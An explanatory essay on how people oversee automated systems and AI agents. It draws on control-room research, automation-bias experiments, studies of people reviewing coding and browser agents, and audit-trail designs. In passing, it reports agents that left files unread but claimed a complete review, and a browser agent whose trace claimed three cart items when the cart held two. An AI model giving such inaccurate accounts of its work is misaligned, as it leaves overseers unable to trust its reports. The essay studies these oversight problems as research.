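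Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms help, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working. Another old solution was to make operators write down the readings, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

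Bainbridge was most pessimistic about asking operators to check a computer's decisions. A company installs the computer because it decides better than the operator, who can't follow every calculation in time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". That seems too strong for much office work, because checking an answer can be far easier than producing it. The owner couldn't easily repeat everything an agent did to reconcile a month of invoices, but can find out from one bank statement whether a particular customer paid.

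Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is too big to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". The agents that left files unread but reported a complete review hid their failure.

She suggested that operators could control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. If people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, she thought the computer should work at a speed and by methods they can follow, even if that is less efficient. She also passed on a suggestion to wire the most important readings directly to the control panel and use computer displays for the detail. This is a form of direct access, because the main readings would reach the operator even if the computer was wrong or had stopped working.

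Bainbridge opposed making the computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend planting errors, which might avoid this loss of trust if reviewers learn afterwards which errors were planted.

People who supervise the most reliable systems may need the most training. Suppose the owner of a firm reads 1,000 agent reports a year and one in 200 contains a serious error. The owner has five chances a year to practise spotting one. If a better agent makes a serious error in only one report in 2,000, the owner will see one every two years on average. The firm is much better off with the second agent, but its owner will be less prepared to notice an error.

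Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and did not test the whole argument herself. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* later reviewed three fields that depend on technology and concluded that the ironies had persisted despite large improvements in speed and reliability. It also described a new irony in cloud computing, where cheap computing can make systems less dependable because developers bypass company procedures to get it. The review used case studies to find ironies that persist, so it can't show how common they are.

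### What people know at a given moment

To test ideas like Bainbridge's, researchers need a way to measure whether someone knows what is going on. Mica Endsley, an engineer who worked on cockpits, divided this *situation awareness* into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next.

For the design firm, perceiving means knowing that two invoices are unpaid. Understanding might mean realising that both belong to the firm's largest client, who has never paid late before. Anticipating would mean seeing that the firm may not have enough money for salaries on the 20th. "All but two have paid" gives the owner part of the first level. A good agent could supply the other two, but the owner would then know the agent's assessment and perhaps not the facts behind it.

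The best-known way to measure situation awareness is to freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions. A pilot might have to give the aircraft's altitude, say whether it is climbing, and predict where it will be in two minutes. Researchers then compare the answers with the simulator's data. In other methods, researchers question people while they work or ask them to rate their own awareness. The weakness of self-ratings is that people can't take into account what they don't know they have missed.

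Freezing the simulation mostly tests what people remember, and some researchers think it matters more whether people know where to find the information. They are probably right about office records. Nobody needs to memorise the status of 34 invoices, but the owner does need to know to check the bank statement for a payment that someone marked by hand.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris studied people doing a navigation task with an expert system, an older kind of AI that applies rules written by specialists. When the expert system failed, slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness. The amount of control people had kept made a large difference. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from actively working through the problem to passively receiving an answer.

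This experiment is closer to reading an agent's report than most of the older ones are, because the expert system gave advice about a decision. But its participants knew when the system had failed, and an owner who receives a confident but wrong answer gets no such signal.

### The light at Three Mile Island

People can also watch a display closely and still misjudge the situation if they misunderstand what it measures. This happened on 28 March 1979 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to the October 1979 report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. It should have closed after about ten seconds, but it stuck open.

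A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. The light showed only whether the mechanism that opened the valve had electric power. The power had gone off, so the light was working correctly, but the valve was still open. Cooling water kept escaping through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until the operators closed a backup valve, and part of the reactor core melted.

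The operators had other evidence that the valve might be open, because the pipe beyond it was unusually hot. But a leak had kept the pipe hot for some time, so they discounted the reading, and the light seemed to settle the question.

The plant's indicator showed only that a command had been given, not the valve's state. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to show the position of such valves directly. Orzechowski and colleagues' agents made a similar mistake when they concluded that a file had arrived because a data service had accepted the transfer job. An entry such as "reminder sent" shows what the firm's software did, not whether the customer received anything, and "paid" may record only that somebody clicked a button.

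Direct access therefore has to lead to the right kind of record. The operators could see the light clearly, and looking at it more often would not have helped. They needed to know what turned it off, and people who rarely work with a system themselves may lose that kind of knowledge or never acquire it.

### Four stages of automation

So far, "automation" has covered everything from a warning light to a system that runs a plant. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a way to separate these. Their model has four stages, which apply to the invoice example as follows:

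| Stage | What an agent might do |
|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Fetch November's invoices and pick out the unpaid ones |
| Analysing it | Report that all but two customers have paid and that one payment is unusually late |
| Choosing an action | Decide which customer to chase, and how firmly |
| Carrying it out | Send the reminder or pass the debt to a collector |

An AI summary automates the first two stages, while an agent that acts on the owner's behalf can automate all four. NASA training slides simplify the stages into two questions, "what's going on" and "what do we do?", and a summary answers only the first.

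Automation can also have more or less authority within a stage. When choosing an action, for instance, it might offer the owner three options, act unless the owner objects within a day, or act without asking. Researchers say a system has a higher *degree of automation* if it covers later stages or has more authority within a stage.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the theory that a higher degree of automation (DOA) helps while the system works and does more harm when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis that pooled the results of 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation.

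The experiments had measured different things in different ways, so the meta-analysis used only rankings. It ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, and ranked them again by how well people did, treating two conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. It then calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. Without ties, the formula is:

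τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

With three conditions there are three pairs. If more automation meant better results in all three, τ would be 1. If it did so in two pairs and the third went the other way, τ would be (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. The averages across experiments were:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
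| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.509 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 |

More automation tended to improve routine performance but also to make people less aware and less able to take over. It probably also made the work feel easier, though that result just missed statistical significance.

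The benefit was more consistent than the harm. Five of the nine experiments found that people did worse after a failure if they had been using more automation. Of the 11 experiments that measured situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no difference and two found an improvement. One of those two was *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 experiment with 30 people.

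These correlations also don't measure the size of the harm. A takeover that took one second longer would count the same as one that took a minute longer if both differences were statistically significant. Small experiments often miss real differences, and the meta-analysis would have recorded those as ties.

The trade-off looked much stronger in the six experiments that compared automation of information with automation that also chose actions. Among these, the correlation was 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure. The −0.90 correlation is therefore weak evidence of how sharp the boundary is between analysing information and choosing an action, though it is a good reason to suspect that one exists.

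A plausible explanation is that people who have to choose an action need to think about the situation, even if a machine has gathered the facts, whereas people who only approve an action can skip that step. For example, a business owner who reads a summary and decides which customer to phone will probably remember the customer and the amount, but an owner whose agent sends all the reminders may not know which customers were late.

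On this evidence, an agent that acts is riskier than one that only summarises, at least when the owner suddenly has to do the work. The experiments are weaker evidence about wrong summaries. Performance after a failure meant how well people did the task by hand once the automation had completely broken down, which is easy to notice. If a summary leaves out an overdue invoice, an alert, careful owner can still make the wrong decision, because the mistake came before the choice. Some experiments did count cases where people followed wrong advice or missed a problem the automation hadn't pointed out, but the meta-analysis treated those errors as signs of poor situation awareness and combined them with other measures.

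### Students and professionals

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubt that these results apply to experts. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students. One of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise, and another gave military personnel a futuristic task that only partly matched their expertise. This leaves one experiment with airline pilots and one with air traffic controllers.

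The four experiments offer little support for the trade-off. More automation improved routine performance for the pilots, made it worse in one of the military experiments and made no significant difference in the other two. None of the three experiments that measured situation awareness found an effect. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured how people performed after a breakdown, and it found no significant difference either. However, the experiments were small, with six participants in one and three per condition in another, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

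Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then published their own test. Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room, with four degrees of automation. During the scenario a pressure relief valve stuck open, much as one did at Three Mile Island, and the crew had to recognise the need to close a backup valve. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and neither their workload nor their handling of the fault changed significantly. The theory had predicted that the crews with the most automation would know least about the plant and cope worst.

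Wickens and colleagues welcomed a study with professionals but denied that it had tested their theory. They raised five objections:

- The valve failed, but the software that guided crews through the procedures did not. A tool that helps people manage faults might well improve their performance as long as it keeps working.
- The measure of situation awareness asked crews how important various readings were, and compared their answers with those of experts. Knowing that a valve is important is different from knowing that it is open.
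- The crews themselves reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, and the study gave this little weight.
- Only eight crews took part, which may be too few to detect a difference in how they handled the fault.
- The study had no measure of routine performance, so it could not compare good days with bad ones.

The Three Mile Island operators show why the second objection matters. They surely knew that the relief valve was important, but they wrongly believed it was closed.

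Jamieson and Skraaning answered some of this. They added data from two more scenarios, which made the test much more likely to detect an effect, but the degree of automation still made no significant difference to how crews handled faults. They also suggested that crews may have felt out of the loop because the software was new to them.

The first objection is the most relevant here, because an owner who relies on an agent's report needs to notice the agent's own mistakes. The nuclear study shows that automation can help skilled people deal with a fault outside the automation, much as an agent might help its owner by spotting a duplicate bill. It doesn't show that the same people would notice if the software gave them a wrong instruction. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that their meta-analysis had too few studies of real operators doing complex work, and they consider it an open question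 whether the trade-off applies there.

Both sides could be right about their own evidence. A student who learned a task that morning has only the automation to rely on, while a licensed operator has years of training and colleagues in the same room. If so, an owner who knows bookkeeping well should cope better than one who doesn't, and it would matter how long that knowledge lasts.

### Losing a skill

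A field study from Poland, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the skill needed to notice faults may fade within months. It covered four centres where doctors examine the bowel with a camera. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the video, and afterwards the doctors did some examinations with it and some without. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the change.

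The doctors were looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before the system arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, when they worked without it, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The difference is six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the result.

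Several other things might explain the result. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or avoid it, so the patients may have differed. The doctors also examined more patients in the second period, 1,382 (counting those examined with AI) compared with 795 in the first, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. Some critics also doubted that people with so much experience could lose a skill in three months.

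Another figure from the study supports the critics. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. If the system helped at all, something other than lost skill must have lowered the rate, such as the mix of patients or the workload. The doctors may still have lost some skill, but the six-point drop probably overstates how much.

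If the effect is real, it complicates the idea that automating information is fairly safe. The system only pointed out places to look, and the doctors still controlled the camera and decided what to remove. But the system took over some of the searching, and searching was the skill that seemed to suffer. People who let an agent find unpaid invoices might similarly get worse at finding them, even if they still decide what to do about each one.

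### From control rooms to offices

*AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay by a software practitioner, applies Bainbridge's argument to office work in which agents do the tasks and a person watches. The comparison is natural, but the essay includes no measurements, and some findings apply to office work much better than others.

The half-hour limit on attention probably matters least. An owner doesn't watch a ledger continuously, and can read a report on Monday and check it on Tuesday. Offices also rarely need anyone to take over within seconds. Bainbridge thought the simplest solution was to shut a process down automatically where that was easy and cheap, and in an office it often is. An owner can usually pause the agent and spend an afternoon checking the ledger, whereas a pilot can't stop the aircraft to work out what the autopilot has done.

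Records also last longer than an operator's readings, which may be gone within an hour. An unpaid invoice stays in the ledger until somebody deals with it. Forgetting the current state of the books therefore does less harm than forgetting how they work, because the owner can look up the current state but may not notice that their understanding has gone.

In other ways, faults are harder to notice in the office. Aircraft and power plants have instruments that measure their physical state, alarms, and crews who must keep practising. A small firm may have none of these, so an error in its books can go unnoticed for months.

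Laboratory studies may also overstate how well people would notice faults in an office. Many experiments include several failures in one session, and people often miss the first but catch more of the later ones. The owner of the design firm might get one serious error a year, after months of correct answers. The next section covers experiments on people checking AI agents and automated diagnoses, which test this kind of work more directly.

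Bainbridge's idea of regular practice would be easy to adapt. Each quarter, the owner could reconcile one month's invoices by hand before reading the agent's version. In a firm with 34 invoices a month, this might take an hour or two. It would keep the owner familiar with how customers pay and where the records are, and would sometimes reveal an error, though the main purpose would be practice. An owner who has never kept books would have to learn how first.

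## Whether people open the record, and whether it helps

Staying in practice at reading a ledger does little for an owner who never opens it. To catch a mistake in an agent's report, people have to open the record, look at the right part, understand what it shows and act on it. Researchers have watched people attempt each step, and at each step some people failed.

### Readings one click away

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave 56 engineering students in Berlin a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system ran automatically until something broke, such as a valve or a sensor, and an alarm came on. The student then had to identify the cause and order the right repair. An automated aid named the cause for 42 of the students, while the other 14 had to work it out themselves.

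Students could always open the readings behind each diagnosis with one click. Each click showed a tank level, a flow meter or a graph for ten seconds, and students usually needed two to four of these readings to confirm a diagnosis. All the students had trained on the system and passed a test. The researchers had also told them that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that they should check it before ordering a repair.

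Most students checked the aid's diagnoses, opening an average of 93.5 percent of the readings they needed, and this rate held steady over two hours. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students accepted it. The fault wasn't especially hard to diagnose, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified it correctly.

Psychologists call the tendency to accept a system's output and neglect evidence against it *automation bias*. Eleven of the 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, so a failure to look doesn't fully explain the bias. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading when the readings contradicted the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent about their usual time.

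The researchers ran a second experiment, with 88 students, to find out what such people had seen. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it. Six hadn't opened everything they needed. The other five had, but four couldn't correctly report what they had looked at. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow had been much lower. Only one of the 11 had noticed the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, and he couldn't clearly explain why.

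Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Four people is a small number, and students who had just accepted a diagnosis may have adjusted their memory of the readings to fit it. But the timings in the first experiment also suggest that these students didn't take in what they saw. An owner who opens the ledger expecting to find an invoice marked "paid" could make the same mistake.

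The error rate depends heavily on the set-up. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey), an earlier paper on the second experiment, reports that between 20 and 75 percent of participants in previous studies of this kind had followed a wrong diagnosis.

The aid was still worth having. Students who used it diagnosed almost all the ordinary faults correctly, compared with about 91 percent for students working alone. Suppose that people with an aid are always right when the aid is right, and catch 57 percent of its errors, as in the first experiment. If the aid is wrong in a share p of cases, they get 1 − 0.43p of the answers right. That falls to 0.91 when p is about 0.21, so the aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before people did better without it. People would probably become more alert if it failed that often, which would raise the threshold. The calculation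 also treats all mistakes as equally serious, when some are far worse than others.

Seeing the aid fail made people more careful. In the second experiment, the aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 students accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44. Their trust in the aid slowly recovered as it gave correct diagnoses, but they kept checking more thoroughly. Everyone had received the same warning that the aid could fail, so the experience seems to have taught them something the warning didn't.

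The lesson may apply only to the kind of error people experienced, though. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey exposed some of their 24 participants to missed alarms during training. These participants later became less complacent about missed alarms but no better at catching wrong diagnoses. An owner who once caught an agent overlooking an unpaid invoice might likewise watch for missing invoices and still accept a wrong payment date. A wider review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as novices. This is compatible with the Berlin result, in which a bad experience made the error rarer but didn't eliminate it.

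### Code that looked fine

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the work of checking an AI agent. Its 36 participants, who all knew Python, were asked to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Pattie Maes, a co-author, argued in 1997 that people would have to delegate more and more.

The researchers controlled what the agent produced. For each participant, the code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it was wrong but passed the check. Participants could read and edit all the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the check covered only basic functions.

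In one task, which could have come from the design firm, the agent had to write code that added up each member's charges and subtracted refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Someone who reran the supplied example would see nothing wrong, but with a $50 charge and a $50 refund, the code would return $50 instead of zero. Nine of the 12 people who got this version fixed it. In another task, the code was supposed to merge overlapping class times, but it also merged classes when one started exactly when another ended. Only one person in 12 fixed that.

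Altogether, participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. The researchers worked out how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(People fixed the other two defects without going through all of these stages.)

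The biggest drop comes between the first two rows. Nearly everyone did some checking, but many only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its code without telling it what to look for. In five attempts, people saw the revealing evidence but misread it, much as some of the Berlin students had.

People rarely knew that they had missed something, so they had little reason to look again. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts (79 percent), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.08 on the class-times task, which almost everybody got wrong, and 4.50 on the refunds task, which most people got right.

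People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught. Comparing ratings between people was much less useful, because someone who generally gave high ratings wasn't necessarily more careful than someone who gave low ones. An owner might therefore learn more by asking themselves whether they checked as carefully as usual than by asking whether they are sure.

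People also spent longer on tasks where they resolved the defect, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time went to correcting the code and testing it again after they found the defect, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped those who missed it. People who found the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing, which might mean that they were reading and thinking, or that they were waiting for the agent to fix what they had found.

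More skilled programmers resolved more of their silent defects, although the groups were small. The six beginners resolved 17 percent, the 23 intermediate programmers 39 percent and the seven advanced ones 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same is true of accounts, an owner who understands bookkeeping will catch more errors than one who is only used to working with an assistant.

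These were short tasks with planted errors, and nobody's money was at stake. One participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. People may check more carefully when a mistake would harm them, but they would usually have more to check than a single function and less reason to suspect a planted error.

### How long a warning lasts

Dissanayake and colleagues expected people to be more careful after seeing the agent fail. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If this difference is real, a single correct result is enough to make people less careful.

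The evidence for this is thin, though. The 11 attempts came from six people, and two more successes would have raised the rate from 9 to 27 percent. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call it only suggestive. People in the study caught about 39 percent of silent defects that came before the visible failure and 40 percent of those that came after, so seeing a failure made no difference overall.

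In Berlin, by contrast, one early failure made students more careful for the rest of the session. The difference may be due to the kind of failure. The Berlin students first saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis and later had to catch another. In the programming study, the automatic check flagged the broken code. Some participants may have learned from this that the check works, which would not help them catch a defect that it misses.

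Feedback on their own checking may have helped people more. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants which of their solutions had failed. Participants resolved 51 percent of silent defects in the second round, up from 28 percent in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but they produced evidence that could expose the defect in 57 percent of attempts, up from 42, and recognised the defect in 54 percent, up from 31. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks, decided after failing one that "there might be a trap in the questions".

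Everyone got this feedback, so there was no comparison group, and practice alone could explain some of the improvement. Owners rarely get such feedback after reviewing agent reports, and they may not hear about an error they missed until a customer complains.

### Clearer displays and more confident users

If people don't know where to look, a better display might show them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent operates a web browser and displays a trace of its steps alongside screenshots.

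The first study looked at how people check the ordinary trace. One participant asked for a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the trace that the agent had put three items in the shopping cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Direct access here would have meant glancing at the cart.

Another task was harder to check. Participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

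For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries of a finished task, each with links to the screenshots behind it:

- **Flowchart** showed the agent's main steps as boxes joined by arrows.
- **Citation** gave a written justification with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- **Specification** listed what a correct answer had to satisfy, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a family buying a museum membership wouldn't bring guests.

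Participants then had to judge whether the agent's answer was correct. The full trace was always available.

| Design | Right verdicts when the agent was wrong | Right verdicts when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each design was tested on different tasks, so easier tasks could explain some of the leading design's advantage. The reasons people gave for their mistakes are more useful than the ranking. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows the agent's plan but not how well the agent carried out each step. For example, fetching November's invoices, picking out the unpaid ones and counting them is a good plan, but the agent may fetch only ten of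 the invoices.

The third study combined the requirements and assumptions with links into the full trace, and compared this new display with the original. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the original. They judged 77 percent of the answers correctly with the new display and 73 percent with the original, a difference of two verdicts out of 48.

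The averages in the paper imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display led to two more correct verdicts only because people rejected no correct answers with it, whereas they rejected two with the old one. When people missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old. With so few participants, both the gain in speed and the rise in confidence are uncertain, and the gain in speed could easily be due to chance.

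One likely reason for the false confidence is that the ticks reflected the agent's own account of its work. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand, but they followed that account. If the agent wrongly claimed in the trace that it had met a requirement, the new display showed a green tick beside that requirement. The display made the agent's account easier to read but gave people no independent evidence that it was true.

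Participants could also use the browser with either display, and many repeated the task themselves. The researchers think this may have narrowed the difference between the displays' results. The study also didn't test how either display would help someone who had no other way to check. Several participants said they wouldn't go to so much trouble in everyday life, at least when little was at stake.

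### How often people open the sources

The experiments overstate how often people check, because the researchers asked them to. Search engine use is better evidence of what people do when nobody asks. Google now puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above many search results, with links to its sources.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults, who made 68,879 different searches. About 18 percent of the searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on a source in the summary in 1 percent of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits when there was a summary and 15 percent when there wasn't. They stopped browsing altogether in 26 percent of visits with a summary and 16 percent without one.

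People may use summaries for questions that need less reading anyway. In a later paper on the same data, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) accounted for each person's habits and for features of the search, such as its length and whether it was a question. The differences remained, although browsing records alone can't prove that the summaries caused them.

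The 1 percent figure may be slightly too low because the researchers counted only clicks on the first three links in each summary. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 7,583 summaries and found a median of eight links per summary. If people clicked on all eight links equally often, the true rate would be about 2.7 percent. It is probably lower, since people on a computer could see only the first three links without asking for more.

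An experiment gives stronger evidence that the summaries change what people do. Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen randomly removed the summaries for some users and left them for others. The sample was 1,065 people using Chrome on desktop computers, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The researchers report in ProMarket that when a summary appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8 percent and searches without any click rose by 34.5 percent. Most of the lost clicks probably came from people who wanted an answer and would have accepted it from the first page they opened, so the drop doesn't mean that people used to check more.

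Surveys produce much higher figures. The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people for its annual report on how people get their news. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, 42 percent of chatbot users in the report said they always or often click through to the original news source. The Decoder gives a figure of 4 percent from the same report, but that is a share of all respondents, and only about one in ten of them gets news from a chatbot each week. Among chatbot users who click through, 44 percent said they do it to verify facts.

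*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click on links. The survey was done for a publishers' association, which has an interest in the subject because publishers lose readers when people don't click. None of these surveys directly contradicts the 1 percent figure. A person who clicks "often" may still ignore most links, people tend to describe their own habits favorably, and they may have more reason to check news than the results of an ordinary search.

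None of these figures is about people's own records. Most searches matter little, and an owner waiting for $5,000 has more reason to check than someone looking up how long to boil an egg. Still, a company that links to the record under every answer shouldn't assume that its customers will open it. Rare checking also does less good when the record is private. If one reader in a hundred opens the source behind a public summary and reports a mistake, the other 99 may benefit, but a mistake about the design firm's ledger may go unnoticed until the accountant does the year-end books if the owner doesn't open it.

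### What makes a look worthwhile

In these experiments, people with access to the evidence caught between 39 percent of the errors, in the programming study, and 88 percent, in the second Berlin experiment. But they had instructions to check and little else to do, so an owner with a business to run would probably catch fewer. The benefit of access depends largely on what prompts the owner to look and what the owner does next.

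Intuit's advice to verify an answer in QuickBooks "if something looks off" relies on the user's suspicion, which is a poor cue. The silent defects didn't look off, and people were highly confident about most of the ones they missed. A rule that doesn't depend on how the answer looks would work better. For example, the owner could check every answer involving more than $5,000 and a random one in ten of the rest. That would also limit the amount of checking, so the owner would have time to do each check slowly. The Berlin students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than the ones who missed it, though they didn't open noticeably more readings.

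Skill helps people interpret what they find, although the programming study shows only a correlation. It may also help them decide what to look for, which is where most of the failed checks went wrong. The refund test worked because it had only one right answer, which people knew before they ran the code. An owner can do something similar by first deciding what the ledger and the bank statement should contain if the agent is right.

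Suppose the agent reports that customers have paid all but two of November's invoices. If the firm issued 34, the ledger should list 34 with November dates, and an owner who finds only ten has caught the most likely mistake in under a minute. The bank statement should show payments for the 32 paid invoices, except any the firm settled another way, such as with a credit. Writing these numbers down before opening either record helps, because three of the Berlin students remembered a normal reading they had never seen.

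## Audit trails for agents

An owner can catch a wrong answer about November's invoices by comparing the ledger with the bank statement, but few owners will do that every week. Some researchers therefore care more about having agents leave an audit trail, a complete log for someone whose job is to read it, than about giving users the raw records.

### Why an auditor might see more than a user

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes an early version of this argument. Chan, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and eleven co-authors wanted regulators and the public to know who is using agents, where, how and for what. They examined three ways to find out: labels that identify agents, automatic monitoring while an agent works, and activity logs. The company that runs the agent and the services the agent uses would both keep logs.

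One reason for preferring logs is that users see only their own results. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that screens job applications, interviews candidates, decides whom to hire and later reviews the new hires' performance. If the agent is biased, a manager who opens one applicant's file may see nothing wrong. The bias may be clear only to someone who can compare the agent's decisions across many companies.

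Agents can also take several consequential steps before anyone notices, or start other agents to do part of the work. If something goes wrong, an investigator has to establish whether the user, the developer or the company running the agent was responsible. Shareholders face a similar problem with a company's managers, and they rely on auditors instead of inspecting the invoices themselves. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can build agents to produce detailed records automatically, which is an advantage over human employees.

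After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, experts from 13 countries listed auditability among ten principles for managing agents. They meant that authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it works and afterwards. They also wanted developers to give users a way to inspect what an agent had done for them.

The case for auditors is convincing when harm is spread thinly over many people or when the parties dispute who was responsible. It is weaker for the design firm. An auditor may find nothing odd when the agent marks a $5,000 invoice as paid with a valid login and the owner's approval, while the owner may know at once that the record is wrong because the customer phoned yesterday to ask for more time.

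### What an entry holds

An audit trail usually has one entry for each thing the agent does. Suppose a customer emails the design firm to say that a cheque is in the post, and the agent marks the invoice as paid. The entry might look like this:

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 December 2026, 09:14:07 |
| Who asked | The firm's owner: "Bring the November invoices up to date" |
| Which agent | Bookkeeping assistant, version 4.1 |
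| What the agent relied on | Customer's email of 2 December |
| Proposed action | Mark invoice 1187 as paid |
| Rule checked | Changes above $1,000 need approval |
| Approval | Owner, 09:13:52, in reply to "Update 1 invoice?" |
| Tool and arguments | Update invoice; number 1187; status "paid" |
| Result | Status changed from "open" to "paid" |

The ledger would show only that invoice 1187 is paid. The log would show an accountant that the agent changed the status based on an email, and that the owner approved a message that mentioned neither the $5,000 nor the missing cheque. This helps when agents can write to the ledger, because the accountant can distinguish an actual payment from one the agent only inferred.

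Most of these fields come from the design in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026). The design records the proposed action separately from the command that ran, in case the two differ. It also records the software version and, when one agent hands work to another, which agent made the request and how much authority it passed on. *Agent Flight Recorder* recommends that approvals carry a cryptographic signature, because otherwise anyone who can write to the log could fake one by typing in the owner's name.

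*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) also proposes documenting changes to an agent's memory. This would matter if, for example, the agent had wrongly noted in October that a client always pays by cheque and had relied on the note ever since.

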